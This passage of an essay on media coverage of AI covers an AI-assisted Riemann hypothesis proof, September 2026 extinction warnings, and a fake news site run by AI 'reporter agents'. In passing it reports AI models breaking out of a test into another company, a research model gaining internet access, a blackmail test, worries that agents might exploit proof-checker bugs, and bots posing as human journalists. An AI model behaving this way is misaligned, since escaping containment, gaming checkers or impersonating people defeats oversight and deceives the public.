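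Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, which might make a reader suspicious. But the checking programs produced the verdicts, and Sutherland published the files and commands so that anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the work. He also listed two older checkers that didn't process the proof because they didn't support one of its features.

On Saturday the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The statement answers the four questions that Xena had set out nine days earlier:

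- The theorem is the right one. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had tried it and got the same result.
- The code proves that theorem and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including Lean's own and others in different programming languages.

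AI models had helped people find several bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and some Lean users worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. That checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. Breitner has not seen an agent try to cheat Lean unless somebody asked it to, "only publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky.

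The headlines followed the evidence fairly well, though sometimes a few hours late. The Associated Press still used "claims" on Saturday morning, after Sutherland's results had been online overnight. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) used "confirmed" on Sunday, and by Tuesday Williams was using "solved".

### What a non-mathematician could have seen

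Almost nobody who read these stories could follow the mathematics. The table shows what anyone could have seen within about a day of each announcement.

| | Erdős problems, October 2025 | 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | An executive's post on X | A company web page | A note on an employee's own website |
| Outside mathematicians | Bloom called it a misrepresentation | OpenAI's advisers called it "the beginning, not the completion" | Sutherland was publishing checks |
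| New proof released | None | 722 manuscripts | 17 million lines of Lean |
| Machine check | None | Lean code with about 45% | Passed by two independent checkers |
| Taken back | Posts deleted | Three manuscripts withdrawn, with reasons | Nothing |

The announcements don't help readers judge the claims, because a company or its employee made every one of them. If anything, the release with errors had the grander format. A named expert's opinion helps a good deal if the expert has looked at the evidence, as Bloom and Sutherland had. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports the advisers' remark, which was sound advice about the whole collection but didn't identify which manuscripts were right.

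Unlike the other claims, Weil's has a released proof. Releasing a proof doesn't guarantee that it is correct, since the three withdrawn manuscripts were public too, but it lets outsiders check for mistakes. The machine check is the strongest sign of correctness in the table, as long as someone has confirmed that it covers the theorem in the headline.

A list of withdrawals is evidence that people are checking the work and that the company is keeping a record, though readers can easily take it only as an admission that the work is poor. OpenAI attached a notice to each withdrawn manuscript explaining the gap in the argument. By contrast, when its staff deleted their posts in 2025, readers had to piece together what had happened from screenshots and news articles.

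### Why motive doesn't settle it

A sceptic who dismissed every mathematical claim by an AI company would have been right in October 2025, but wrong about the Jacobian conjecture, much of OpenAI's collection and the Riemann hypothesis. The companies' motives hardly changed in that time. OpenAI wanted to look like the leader in both years, and Anthropic has probably rarely wanted good news more than in the week of its listing. Readers therefore can't use motive to distinguish the false claim from the true ones. The evidence the companies released did change, from none to a proof that anyone with a powerful computer could check.

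Four cases are too few to show how often such claims are true, and believing every claim would have been no better than dismissing every one. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for the proof and to doubt a company that doesn't provide one. Once the proof is public and has passed the checks, the motive is no longer a reason to doubt the claim.

Mathematical claims are the easiest to check, however. No program can check whether an AI tool made a company more productive or whether a model is safe to release. The closest substitute is to publish the data and methods so that outsiders can look for mistakes, which MIT NANDA didn't do for its 95% figure.

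### Whose discovery it was

Lean cannot check who came up with the ideas in a proof. Weil had left out everyone who solved the ten Erdős problems by describing them as "previously unsolved", and complaints about credit continued after AI began producing its own proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations for flowing fluids, in 88 hours. That figure covers only the last stretch of the work. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) compares it with the human research that came before and asks what counts as an AI discovery.

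OpenAI seems to have accepted part of the criticism. Its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, announced that independent mathematicians would guide how the company reviews and communicates results. Alongside the October manuscripts, OpenAI promised better citations in future releases, which suggests that the existing citations weren't good enough.

The companies' accounts of how the AI worked are also harder to verify than the theorems. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, but outsiders can't try the same prompts because only OpenAI has the model. Researchers objected to the model being closed partly because of this. Even where a computer has checked the proof, readers have to rely on OpenAI's word that most results took a single prompt.

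Headline writers divided the credit differently. Fortune's headline on the Jacobian conjecture credited AI with cracking the problem, while the Associated Press credited the Riemann proof to an "Anthropic worker" who had "the help of AI". The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and didn't mention Claude.

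## The extinction warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, forecasts that AI may kill everyone led the evening news on American television. The story began with one employee's resignation, and within a week the heads of three AI companies and the US president had joined in. No computer can check these forecasts the way several computers checked the Riemann proof within a day.

### Seven posts and a reply

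On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In seven posts, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and "self-improving" means AI would help build its own successors.

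Coxon's post, which caused most of the alarm, was about other people's beliefs. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private.

The Wall Street Journal already had an interview with Coxon. Its report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, described colleagues using words like "crunchtime" and "endgame". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) relates that sceptics found the Journal's article had gone up 18 minutes before the thread, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. The timing suggests Coxon had planned the announcement with a newspaper, as people who leave a job with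 a public message often do, but it doesn't show that anyone had planned what his colleagues did next.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI do what people intend), replied 83 minutes after the first post. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the reply. "Jacob is correct here", Hubinger wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo, and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that it was a time for "extreme caution".

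Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity* (2026) reported that Coxon's first post had over 115 million views on Wednesday 9 September. It had 150 million by Thursday afternoon and 169 million by Sunday. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), published on Tuesday 15 September, gives the same figure as Sunday's. So about two thirds of the views came in the first day or so, and the post had nearly stopped spreading by the time the television networks led with the story.

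In a report that Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight", but that figure counted views. X counts a view each time it displays a post, and one person can see the same post several times, so the number of people was probably lower.

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which came with a similar warning, had drawn 6 million views. paddo thinks Coxon's post drew 28 times as many because senior colleagues confirmed it. The timing fits, but by 10 September Hubinger's reply had 37 million views and Coxon's post had about 150 million, so many people who saw the post may never have seen the confirmation. The public had also spent the summer reading about the Hugging Face break-in, which happened after Leike resigned.

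### What happened to "more than 10%"

Several headlines repeated the probability Hubinger gave in his reply. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) attributed it to a researcher and kept "more than", but left out the time frame of a decade. McGreevy (2026) included the time frame as well in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* for Fox Business. The BBC's report, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes, included Hubinger's statement that the risk from existing models was "low". Maxwell (2026) also included that statement in a summary for the local news site SFist, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, but the headline rounded "more than 10%" down to 10%.

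Other writers changed the claim. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon, even though the key points under the headline distinguish between the two men's claims. Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. Hubinger, who thinks today's models pose little risk, would presumably expect most of the danger to come after 2030.

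The celebrity site TMZ left out the percentage but kept the date. Its article *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) promised to tell readers "just how much time we have left", but Coxon had reported only that colleagues in the industry believed AI could kill everyone by 2030. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, also treated this possibility as a firm prediction, though he rejected it. His headline assures the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that AI "is not going to" kill everyone by 2030.

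### From the weekend to the president

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI then echoed him, according to an AFP report that RTL Today published as *Truth Social posts* (2026). Amodei told CNN on Sunday, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

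Coxon and Amodei disagreed about what to do. Coxon had written that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". As paddo points out, Amodei could agree with the diagnosis and still leave his company in charge of its own speed. Readers who saw only a headline that the two men agree would miss this difference.

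On Monday 14 September, NBC's *Today* opened with the presenter Savannah Guthrie announcing a "Doomsday warning!" On ABC's *World News Tonight*, David Muir began with President Trump's rejection of the "new and dire warnings about AI" and attributed the 10% to "a former AI researcher". The figure came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic; Coxon was the former researcher. WFMD's *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a Fox News column republished by the Maryland radio station, describes both broadcasts. It dates ABC's programme to 15 September, but the programme probably aired on the 14th, because Muir presented Trump's posts of that Monday as the day's news.

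Trump had written six posts on his network, Truth Social. He declared "I am the Hoax Buster" and compared the fear that AI would take over to the Russia investigation and the "Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump then phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles, where Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, took the call on stage. Trump told the audience over the speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". The week before, his AI adviser David Sacks and Sacks's podcast co-hosts had suggested that the uproar was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

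A hoax is a deliberate deception, so Trump was accusing people of not believing their own warnings. He also asked, reasonably, why AI companies would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". One possible answer is that the companies believed the warnings.

### What kind of number this is

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record, because it should rain on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction has never happened and would leave nobody to do the checking. Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, a number for how strongly one person expects something after weighing the evidence. Two careful people can look at the same evidence and give very different numbers.

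Researchers who study extinction say much the same about their own field. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have no precedent, and that this "introduces deep uncertainty". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, goes further and argues that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. Its two main reasons are that human extinction has never happened, so its base rate is zero, and that experts tend to overestimate the risks from their own field.

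The base-rate argument is weaker than it sounds, because any species that checked its own record would find no extinctions, even if it were about to die out. The argument about experts is better, because Hubinger's job is to study how AI could go wrong. That work makes him well informed and perhaps also inclined to expect the worst, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributes to his 10% estimate.

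An estimate like his can rest on experiments such as the blackmail test, which show that models can behave badly under certain conditions, and on trends, which suggest how capable later models might be. But concluding that everyone will die takes further argument. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026), a physicist and science communicator, points out that predicting dangerous abilities by 2030 differs from predicting that companies will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will eliminate humanity, all by the same date.

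Suppose extinction requires four steps: AI becomes far more capable than people, it pursues aims that conflict with theirs, the safeguards fail, and the AI kills everyone. Someone who gives each step a 56% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets about 10% overall (0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 0.098). At 70% per step, the result is 24%, and at 40% it is under 3%. Few people could explain why they chose 56% rather than 40%, yet that choice makes the result about four times as large. Davila Montenegro adds that the uncertainties may be linked, so simply multiplying guesses can mislead.

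Davila Montenegro cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which many respondents gave "meaningful probabilities" to outcomes as bad as extinction, though respondents disagreed a good deal. The survey shows that people outside Anthropic share such worries, but the answers are guesses, and averaging them doesn't measure the risk.

The number can still be useful because it shows that the person responsible for this problem at a leading company doesn't consider the danger remote, which a word like "concerned" would not. Davila Montenegro also thinks credible ways for AI to cause severe harm can justify precautions before anyone has a precise probability.

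### What interviewers asked

Guthrie asked Josh Tyrangiel, a journalist at The Atlantic, "How worried should we be?" He said "Extremely worried" and described the Hugging Face incident. Viewers therefore heard about some evidence, but Guthrie had asked how worried to be, not how a break-in could lead to extinction.

Few reports explained those steps. The BBC did note that Hubinger hadn't spelled out how AI could wipe people out. Marcus complains that he has never seen anyone in the movement explain "with nuance and sophistication" how a superintelligent machine with a motive would kill everyone, and he says Coxon hadn't either. At Fortune, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon failed to answer what she considered "the most essential question", which was what people are supposed to do about it. That was a little unfair, because he had at least raised the idea of a temporary ban.

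The timescale got plenty of attention but was rarely explained. Coxon's "end of the decade" and Hubinger's "next decade" are different periods, and one follow-up question would have shown which one the speaker meant and what he expected to happen first. Stanciuc (2026) was more careful than most. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, she told readers of The Next Web that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, and that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

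Reporters did better at covering financial interests. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His answer doesn't cover OpenAI, where he had worked for longer. The Associated Press mentioned that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which is relevant to Hubinger because he still worked for one of them.

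Some accounts overstated Coxon's experience and others understated it. Fortune's headline described "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but he spent most of those three years at OpenAI and the rest at Anthropic. The political scientist Ian Bremmer told Coxon he was surprised by such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". paddo says Coxon spent four months at Anthropic, but also that he joined in July, which would make it about two. Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction, defends him against false claims about how long he worked there and against an unsupported accusation that he is a Democratic operative.

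Coxon trained models and did not study their safety, so he has no special authority on how likely extinction is. But he had spent three years at the two companies and could report what people there were saying, which was the subject of most of his thread.

Some outlets gave more attention to the most alarming estimates than to disagreement among experts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that researchers give odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". That range leaves out everyone who thinks the risk is 1% or less. Two weeks after the resignation, Linehan (2026) judged in an Irish Times column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage still left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

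### The case that it was news

Hubinger's statement was news because it came from a named person with relevant knowledge who still worked for the company, and he said that his employer had no plan for the problem. If an airline's head of safety put the chance of a fatal crash at more than 10%, newspapers would likewise report it without waiting for an independent estimate. Marcus thinks talk of AI killing everyone has done harm, but he still welcomed the thread for showing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking.

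Later events support Coxon's account of the mood inside the companies. According to its November document *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

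That makes "hoax" very hard to defend, since people pretending to be afraid would have had little reason to keep it up among colleagues for months. The 10% figure could still be wrong, because employees at two companies can share an exaggerated fear, particularly if they read and talk to one another all day. The defence of the coverage therefore works best for reports of what insiders believed, and worst for headlines such as TMZ's that presented the belief as a scheduled event.

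### The case that it was panic for ratings

The Fox News column accuses the networks of wanting to frighten viewers with "Forecasts, not facts". A television presenter has a few seconds to stop people from changing the channel, and "Doomsday warning!" is an effective way to do it. Bonilla (2026) compares three networks in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*. He writes for NewsBusters, a site run by the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as falsehoods in the news media. In his view, ABC and NBC echoed hysterical fears, while CBS covered the same story that evening and let viewers decide for themselves. If he is right about CBS, the other networks could have reported the story without the language of a disaster film.

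The comparison supports a complaint about tone, but the two critics claim more than that. By Monday evening the heads of three competing companies had called for a slowdown and the president had called the danger a hoax. Any network would have led with that news. Bonilla also writes that the "Elitist Media appear to have launched a campaign" for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the biggest companies and keep out their rivals. Several newsrooms choosing the same obvious lead story is not evidence of a campaign. Bonilla's theory that regulation would protect the companies also contradicts Trump's view that it would bankrupt them.

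Fox had the same incentives as the networks it criticized. Fox Business published a 10% headline on 9 September, ten days before the column, and Fox News later had Coxon on as a guest. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Bode (2026), from the opposite side of politics, also blames media that depend on advertising and clicks. The earlier evidence about newsrooms suggests that this incentive is real. But high ratings for these broadcasts wouldn't prove that the networks had exaggerated, because important news attracts viewers too.

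### The case that it was free advertising

*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) begins, "Don't believe the criti-hype." Jones applies the term to technology companies' warnings about their own products. Warning that a product could end humanity implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors and customers. Jones writes that when a new catastrophe is announced, he can no longer tell whether it is serious or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner". Anthropic held its IPO in November.

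Bode argues in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that talk of doomsday helps companies overstate what their software can do, prepares the way for laws that protect them from competitors, distances executives from their bad decisions, and distracts the public. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, a column for the French media-criticism site Arrêt sur images, Prévost (2026) called the week a media panic "au plus grand plaisir de l'industrie" (to the industry's great delight).

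The accusation can mean that the companies issue warnings in order to sell, or only that they benefit from warnings whoever issues them and why. Coxon is a poor example of the first. He gave up shares, left the industry and suggested a ban that would have hurt both of his former employers. OpenAI's pause was also an odd way to advertise, since the company stopped its most valuable work for more than a week. (It had an incident to deal with, so the pause isn't proof of a general change of heart either.)

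It is harder to say whether the companies benefited. Marcus writes that investors "toss in billions more" every time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. But investors were also watching the products improve in those years, so the timing doesn't show that the warnings brought in the money. In the short run, the warnings may have had the opposite effect, since AFP reported that the alarm had sent stocks falling. Anthropic listed successfully two months later, but nobody knows what its shares would have fetched without the warnings.

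Critics can also make the accusation fit almost anything a company does, by treating a warning as a boast about its product and reassurance as a sales pitch. The better test is whether the company gives up money or time. By that test, Amodei's "I agree with Jacob" counted for very little on the day he said it, as paddo noted, and the pause at OpenAI counted for somewhat more.

Bode and Jones are right that neither Coxon's thread nor Hubinger's reply gave evidence of how extinction would come about. Both critics also made claims of their own that don't hold up:

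- Bode writes that Coxon expects software to gain "full human-level awareness", and that Hubinger's 10% is the chance that it "goes sentient". Hubinger's reply doesn't mention awareness, and Coxon's warning was about systems that could "hack anything" and acquire money and power. A program could do these things without being aware of anything.
- On 24 September, Bode wrote that nobody was "slowing down their pursuit of power or wealth". OpenAI was on the fifth day of its pause. He may have had no way of knowing that, but he stated it as a fact. He has a better case over the longer term, since the training resumed.
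- Jones writes that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps to build better AI. Anthropic had estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company's own models supplied the ratings and people still supervised the work, so this is weak evidence of a runaway process, but it isn't "none".
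- Jones also includes loss of control in a list of predictions of which "none" has come to pass. He was writing three months after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into another company.

### The case that it was a distraction

Jones first published his article with Pull The Plug, a group that campaigns against the harms of AI. He accuses the industry of using talk of extinction to hide everyday damage such as copyright theft, bias and pollution. Bode's examples include software that makes it harder for people to get health care. A television programme that devotes an hour to what might happen by 2036 can't use that hour to interview a patient turned down by an insurer's software. Companies also benefit when attention goes to future victims, because those victims can't sue them.

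This criticism is the most persuasive, partly because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on whether the risk is real. Its weakness is that it assumes attention to one subject reduces attention to the other. Davila Montenegro considers protecting people today and investigating severe future risks "compatible responsibilities". Jones seems to agree in part, since he accepts that AI could help build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and regrets that exaggerated predictions make people take those dangers less seriously.

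AFP's report on Trump's posts covered both subjects. It explained that data centres had become a major issue in the November elections and that Americans increasingly opposed them because of the energy they use. But one article can't show that the extinction story took no space from others. That would require counting what newsrooms published about health care, copyright and electricity bills before and after 8 September.

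## A fake news site, and the business ties of real newsrooms

Critics of the September coverage inferred from the choice of stories that newsrooms were serving someone else's interests. There is better evidence that a website called The Wire by Acutus does this, and somebody seems to have built it for that purpose.

In mid-April 2026, an Acutus reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, to ask for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies. Johnston writes in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the email looked suspicious because it used loaded framing and already gave the article's full title, and because Chen offered only a "written Q&A" and wrote from a generic address. Johnston also could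 find no trace of a Michael Chen at Acutus. PauseAI, a group that wants a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, reports in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that Chen had emailed it in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

### What the site's code gave away

Acutus launched on 29 December 2025 and in under four months published 94 articles on Senate races, drug prices, nuclear energy, cryptocurrency and AI. Its operators promised "expert-sourced journalism" and "independent reporting", but the site had no masthead, bylines or named editors.

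Johnston ran all 94 articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classified 69% as entirely AI-written, another 28% as partly AI-written, and the remaining three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, and Johnston takes Pangram's very low error rate largely on trust. But if humans had written all 94 articles, even a detector that wrongly flagged one in ten would have flagged only about nine, and Pangram flagged 91.

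The site's code is better evidence. A website sends each visitor's browser the code that runs its pages, and Acutus's code included parts of the operators' private editing screen. Those parts included a box for "AI Background Context", a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". Johnston concludes that Chen was an AI agent, which would explain why Calvin couldn't have a phone call.

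Anyone with a browser could also open the site's database, which recorded how each article was reviewed. Software checked the quotations, sources, facts and style, and suggested corrections, which a person presumably accepted or rejected. The median time from the first decision to the last was 44 seconds, too short to phone a source, and publication followed a median of ten seconds later. The software's overall verdict on 42 of the 94 articles was "needs_revision", but the operators published them anyway.

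Many of the quotations seem to come from older web pages. But Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been "pleased to share my thoughts" with Acutus, which he thought was the work of independent journalists. Other articles quoted unnamed Republican strategists, whose remarks always supported the side the article favoured.

### Articles that few people read

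About 15% of the articles, or roughly 14, were about AI. They criticized Anthropic and states regulating AI, whether run by Democrats or Republicans, and blamed journalists and grassroots campaigners for recent violence against OpenAI. PauseAI complains that Acutus accused AI safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism" after an attack on Sam Altman's home.

One article attacked John Sherman, a broadcast journalist turned AI safety campaigner. Sherman had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Any newspaper could fairly have criticized that remark, but Acutus also named the clients of Sherman's separate video business and reported that it had "contacted each of the organizations" to ask whether they would keep working with him.

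Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* calls Acutus a "dismal failure" with almost no traffic, and says it has published nothing since Johnston's article. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site, and the exposé almost certainly reached more people than Acutus ever had.

A site like this can do damage without readers, though. Sherman can lose work if his clients get a letter asking whether they stand by him, even if none of them opens the article. The operators also offered their stories free to other publishers as a "wire service", and made the site's pages easy for AI companies' software to collect. They may have hoped that chatbots would repeat the articles, but there is no evidence that any did.

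Other groups run similar sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has counted more than 3,700 AI-generated spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023, according to Plagiarism Today. *Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites* (Legum, 2026) describes several sites published by One Nation, a political group that doesn't have to name its donors. One of them, the Alaska Navigator, advertises "independent news" and ran an article without a byline about Senator Dan Sullivan's fight against fentanyl. Acutus had also favoured Sullivan's campaign.

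### Who was behind it

Johnston's headline continues, "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it." A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, independently of candidates. The claims vary a lot in strength.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of the articles | The site's code and database, and a detector | Strong |
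| The head of the PR firm Novus promoted Acutus and appeared in it | His posts on X and an Acutus article | Strong |
| Novus ran Acutus | Articles that suited its clients | Plausible, without direct proof |
| A contractor of the super PAC used Acutus | The super PAC's own statement | Strong |
| The super PAC knew about it or ordered it | A shared business partner and similar arguments | Unproven and denied |
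| OpenAI paid for it | Its president's donations to the super PAC, and an ally's text messages | Weak and denied |

Novus Public Affairs is a Republican public-relations firm. Its president, Patrick Hynes, wrote one of the four posts on X and shared another. Acutus quoted him praising the housing policy of New Hampshire's governor, which suited a home builders' association on Novus's public client list. The list also includes PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group. Acutus attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen in the American prescription drug market, ten days before President Trump signed a reform of their business that PhRMA had spent heavily to get.

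That is a lot of overlap, but Johnston cites no registration record, invoice or admission showing that Novus owned the site. Novus could have been one customer among several. Johnston also faults Acutus for quoting Hynes without disclosing that his firm was apparently running the site, but that complaint depends on the same inference about who ran it.

Novus also lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. When the super PAC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI, with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These connections are public, but they don't show who paid for the articles about AI, because a PR firm with many clients doesn't do all of its work for any one of them.

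Leading the Future then supplied better evidence than Johnston had. In a statement that the newsletter Obsolete quotes, the super PAC denied that it had known of Acutus or used it, but said, "It appears that a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended its work with that vendor. In the statement, it didn't name the vendor or explain what the vendor used the site for.

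The group may not have known, since political campaigns buy services from firms that hire other firms. But in June its sister organisation, Build American AI, admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Two such vendors in about six weeks suggest carelessness at best.

OpenAI's role is the hardest part to establish. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), the company said it had never donated to a super PAC, that Brockman supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that it had no "visibility into their operations". It also condemned astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as the work of ordinary citizens.

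But a month earlier, Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, had texted Transformer that four entities were funding him and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer had also written that his group's money came through the super PAC, so he may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. OpenAI admits that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, gave advice when the super PAC was starting up.

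The phrase "OpenAI's super PAC" overstates OpenAI's role, given the known figures. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, according to Transformer, while the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, twice as much in total. Public filings probably won't show who paid for Acutus. Super PACs have to report their finances, so Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) could report how much money Leading the Future had left at the end of June. But Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, and a payment to a contractor doesn't show whom the contractor hired.

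### An exposé with interests of its own

Model Republic, which published the exposé, belongs to The Midas Project, so Johnston campaigns on the companies he was investigating. He also writes in the article that the super PAC's allies had targeted him through an anonymous account. Encode and PauseAI, which reported emails from Chen, are also on the side that Acutus attacked. One reader commented that the article would be better if its author explained who he was and where his funding came from, and that Model Republic's "about" page named no author. The article does have a byline, but the comment is fair because Model Republic had just criticized another site for having no masthead.

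Much of the exposé doesn't depend on trusting Johnston. When it appeared, anyone could visit Acutus and look for a byline, read the code in a browser, or work out the 44 seconds from the database. Novus had published its client list, and Fuller had written his own LinkedIn post. Readers could also run the articles through Pangram, though they would then have to trust Pangram. The email to Calvin is harder to verify because an interested party supplied the screenshot. As with the Riemann proof, Johnston's motive matters least for findings that outsiders could check, and most for the question of who paid.

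Other outlets repeated the checkable findings fairly accurately but were less careful about who paid for the site. Even Model Republic seems to have wavered, because its headline describes the super PAC as "funding" the site, while the article's web address has "using". Leading the Future's statement fits "using" better. Tom's Hardware used "linked" in its headline, *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. Landymore's headline, *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, names OpenAI but not the super PAC, although the article calls the connection "circumstantial". PauseAI wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI. Plagiarism Today has the most careful headline, which mentions only a PR firm, but the article later describes the site as "backed by massive companies".

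### Money in ordinary newsrooms

Real news outlets also take money from people with a stake in AI, and most of them do it openly. The most common arrangement is a licensing deal. The Associated Press let OpenAI train its models on AP articles in exchange for access to the company's tools and expertise, Columbia Journalism Review reported. The Washington Post made a deal in April 2025 that lets ChatGPT summarize, quote and link to its articles, according to a list kept by the software vendor Profound.

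*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a reported value of more than $250 million for OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal. It also counts about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and copyright owners of all kinds by April 2026.

The Decoder reports that Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor, considers such payments hush money and "pure lobbying" to head off more copyright lawsuits. He may be right about OpenAI's motive, but selling articles to a company that wants them is also ordinary business. How OpenAI picks its partners is more worrying. A leaked sales presentation promised deals to "select, high-quality editorial partners", and Columbia Journalism Review points out that nobody outside the company knows how it judges quality. A publisher hoping to be chosen therefore can't rule out that friendly coverage would help.

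Publishers that sue AI companies have the opposite interest. The New York Times has filed lawsuits over generative AI, and it would gain if judges and the public came to see AI companies as taking other people's work. A reader who is wary of the Post's coverage because of its licence should be equally wary of the Times's coverage because of its lawsuits.

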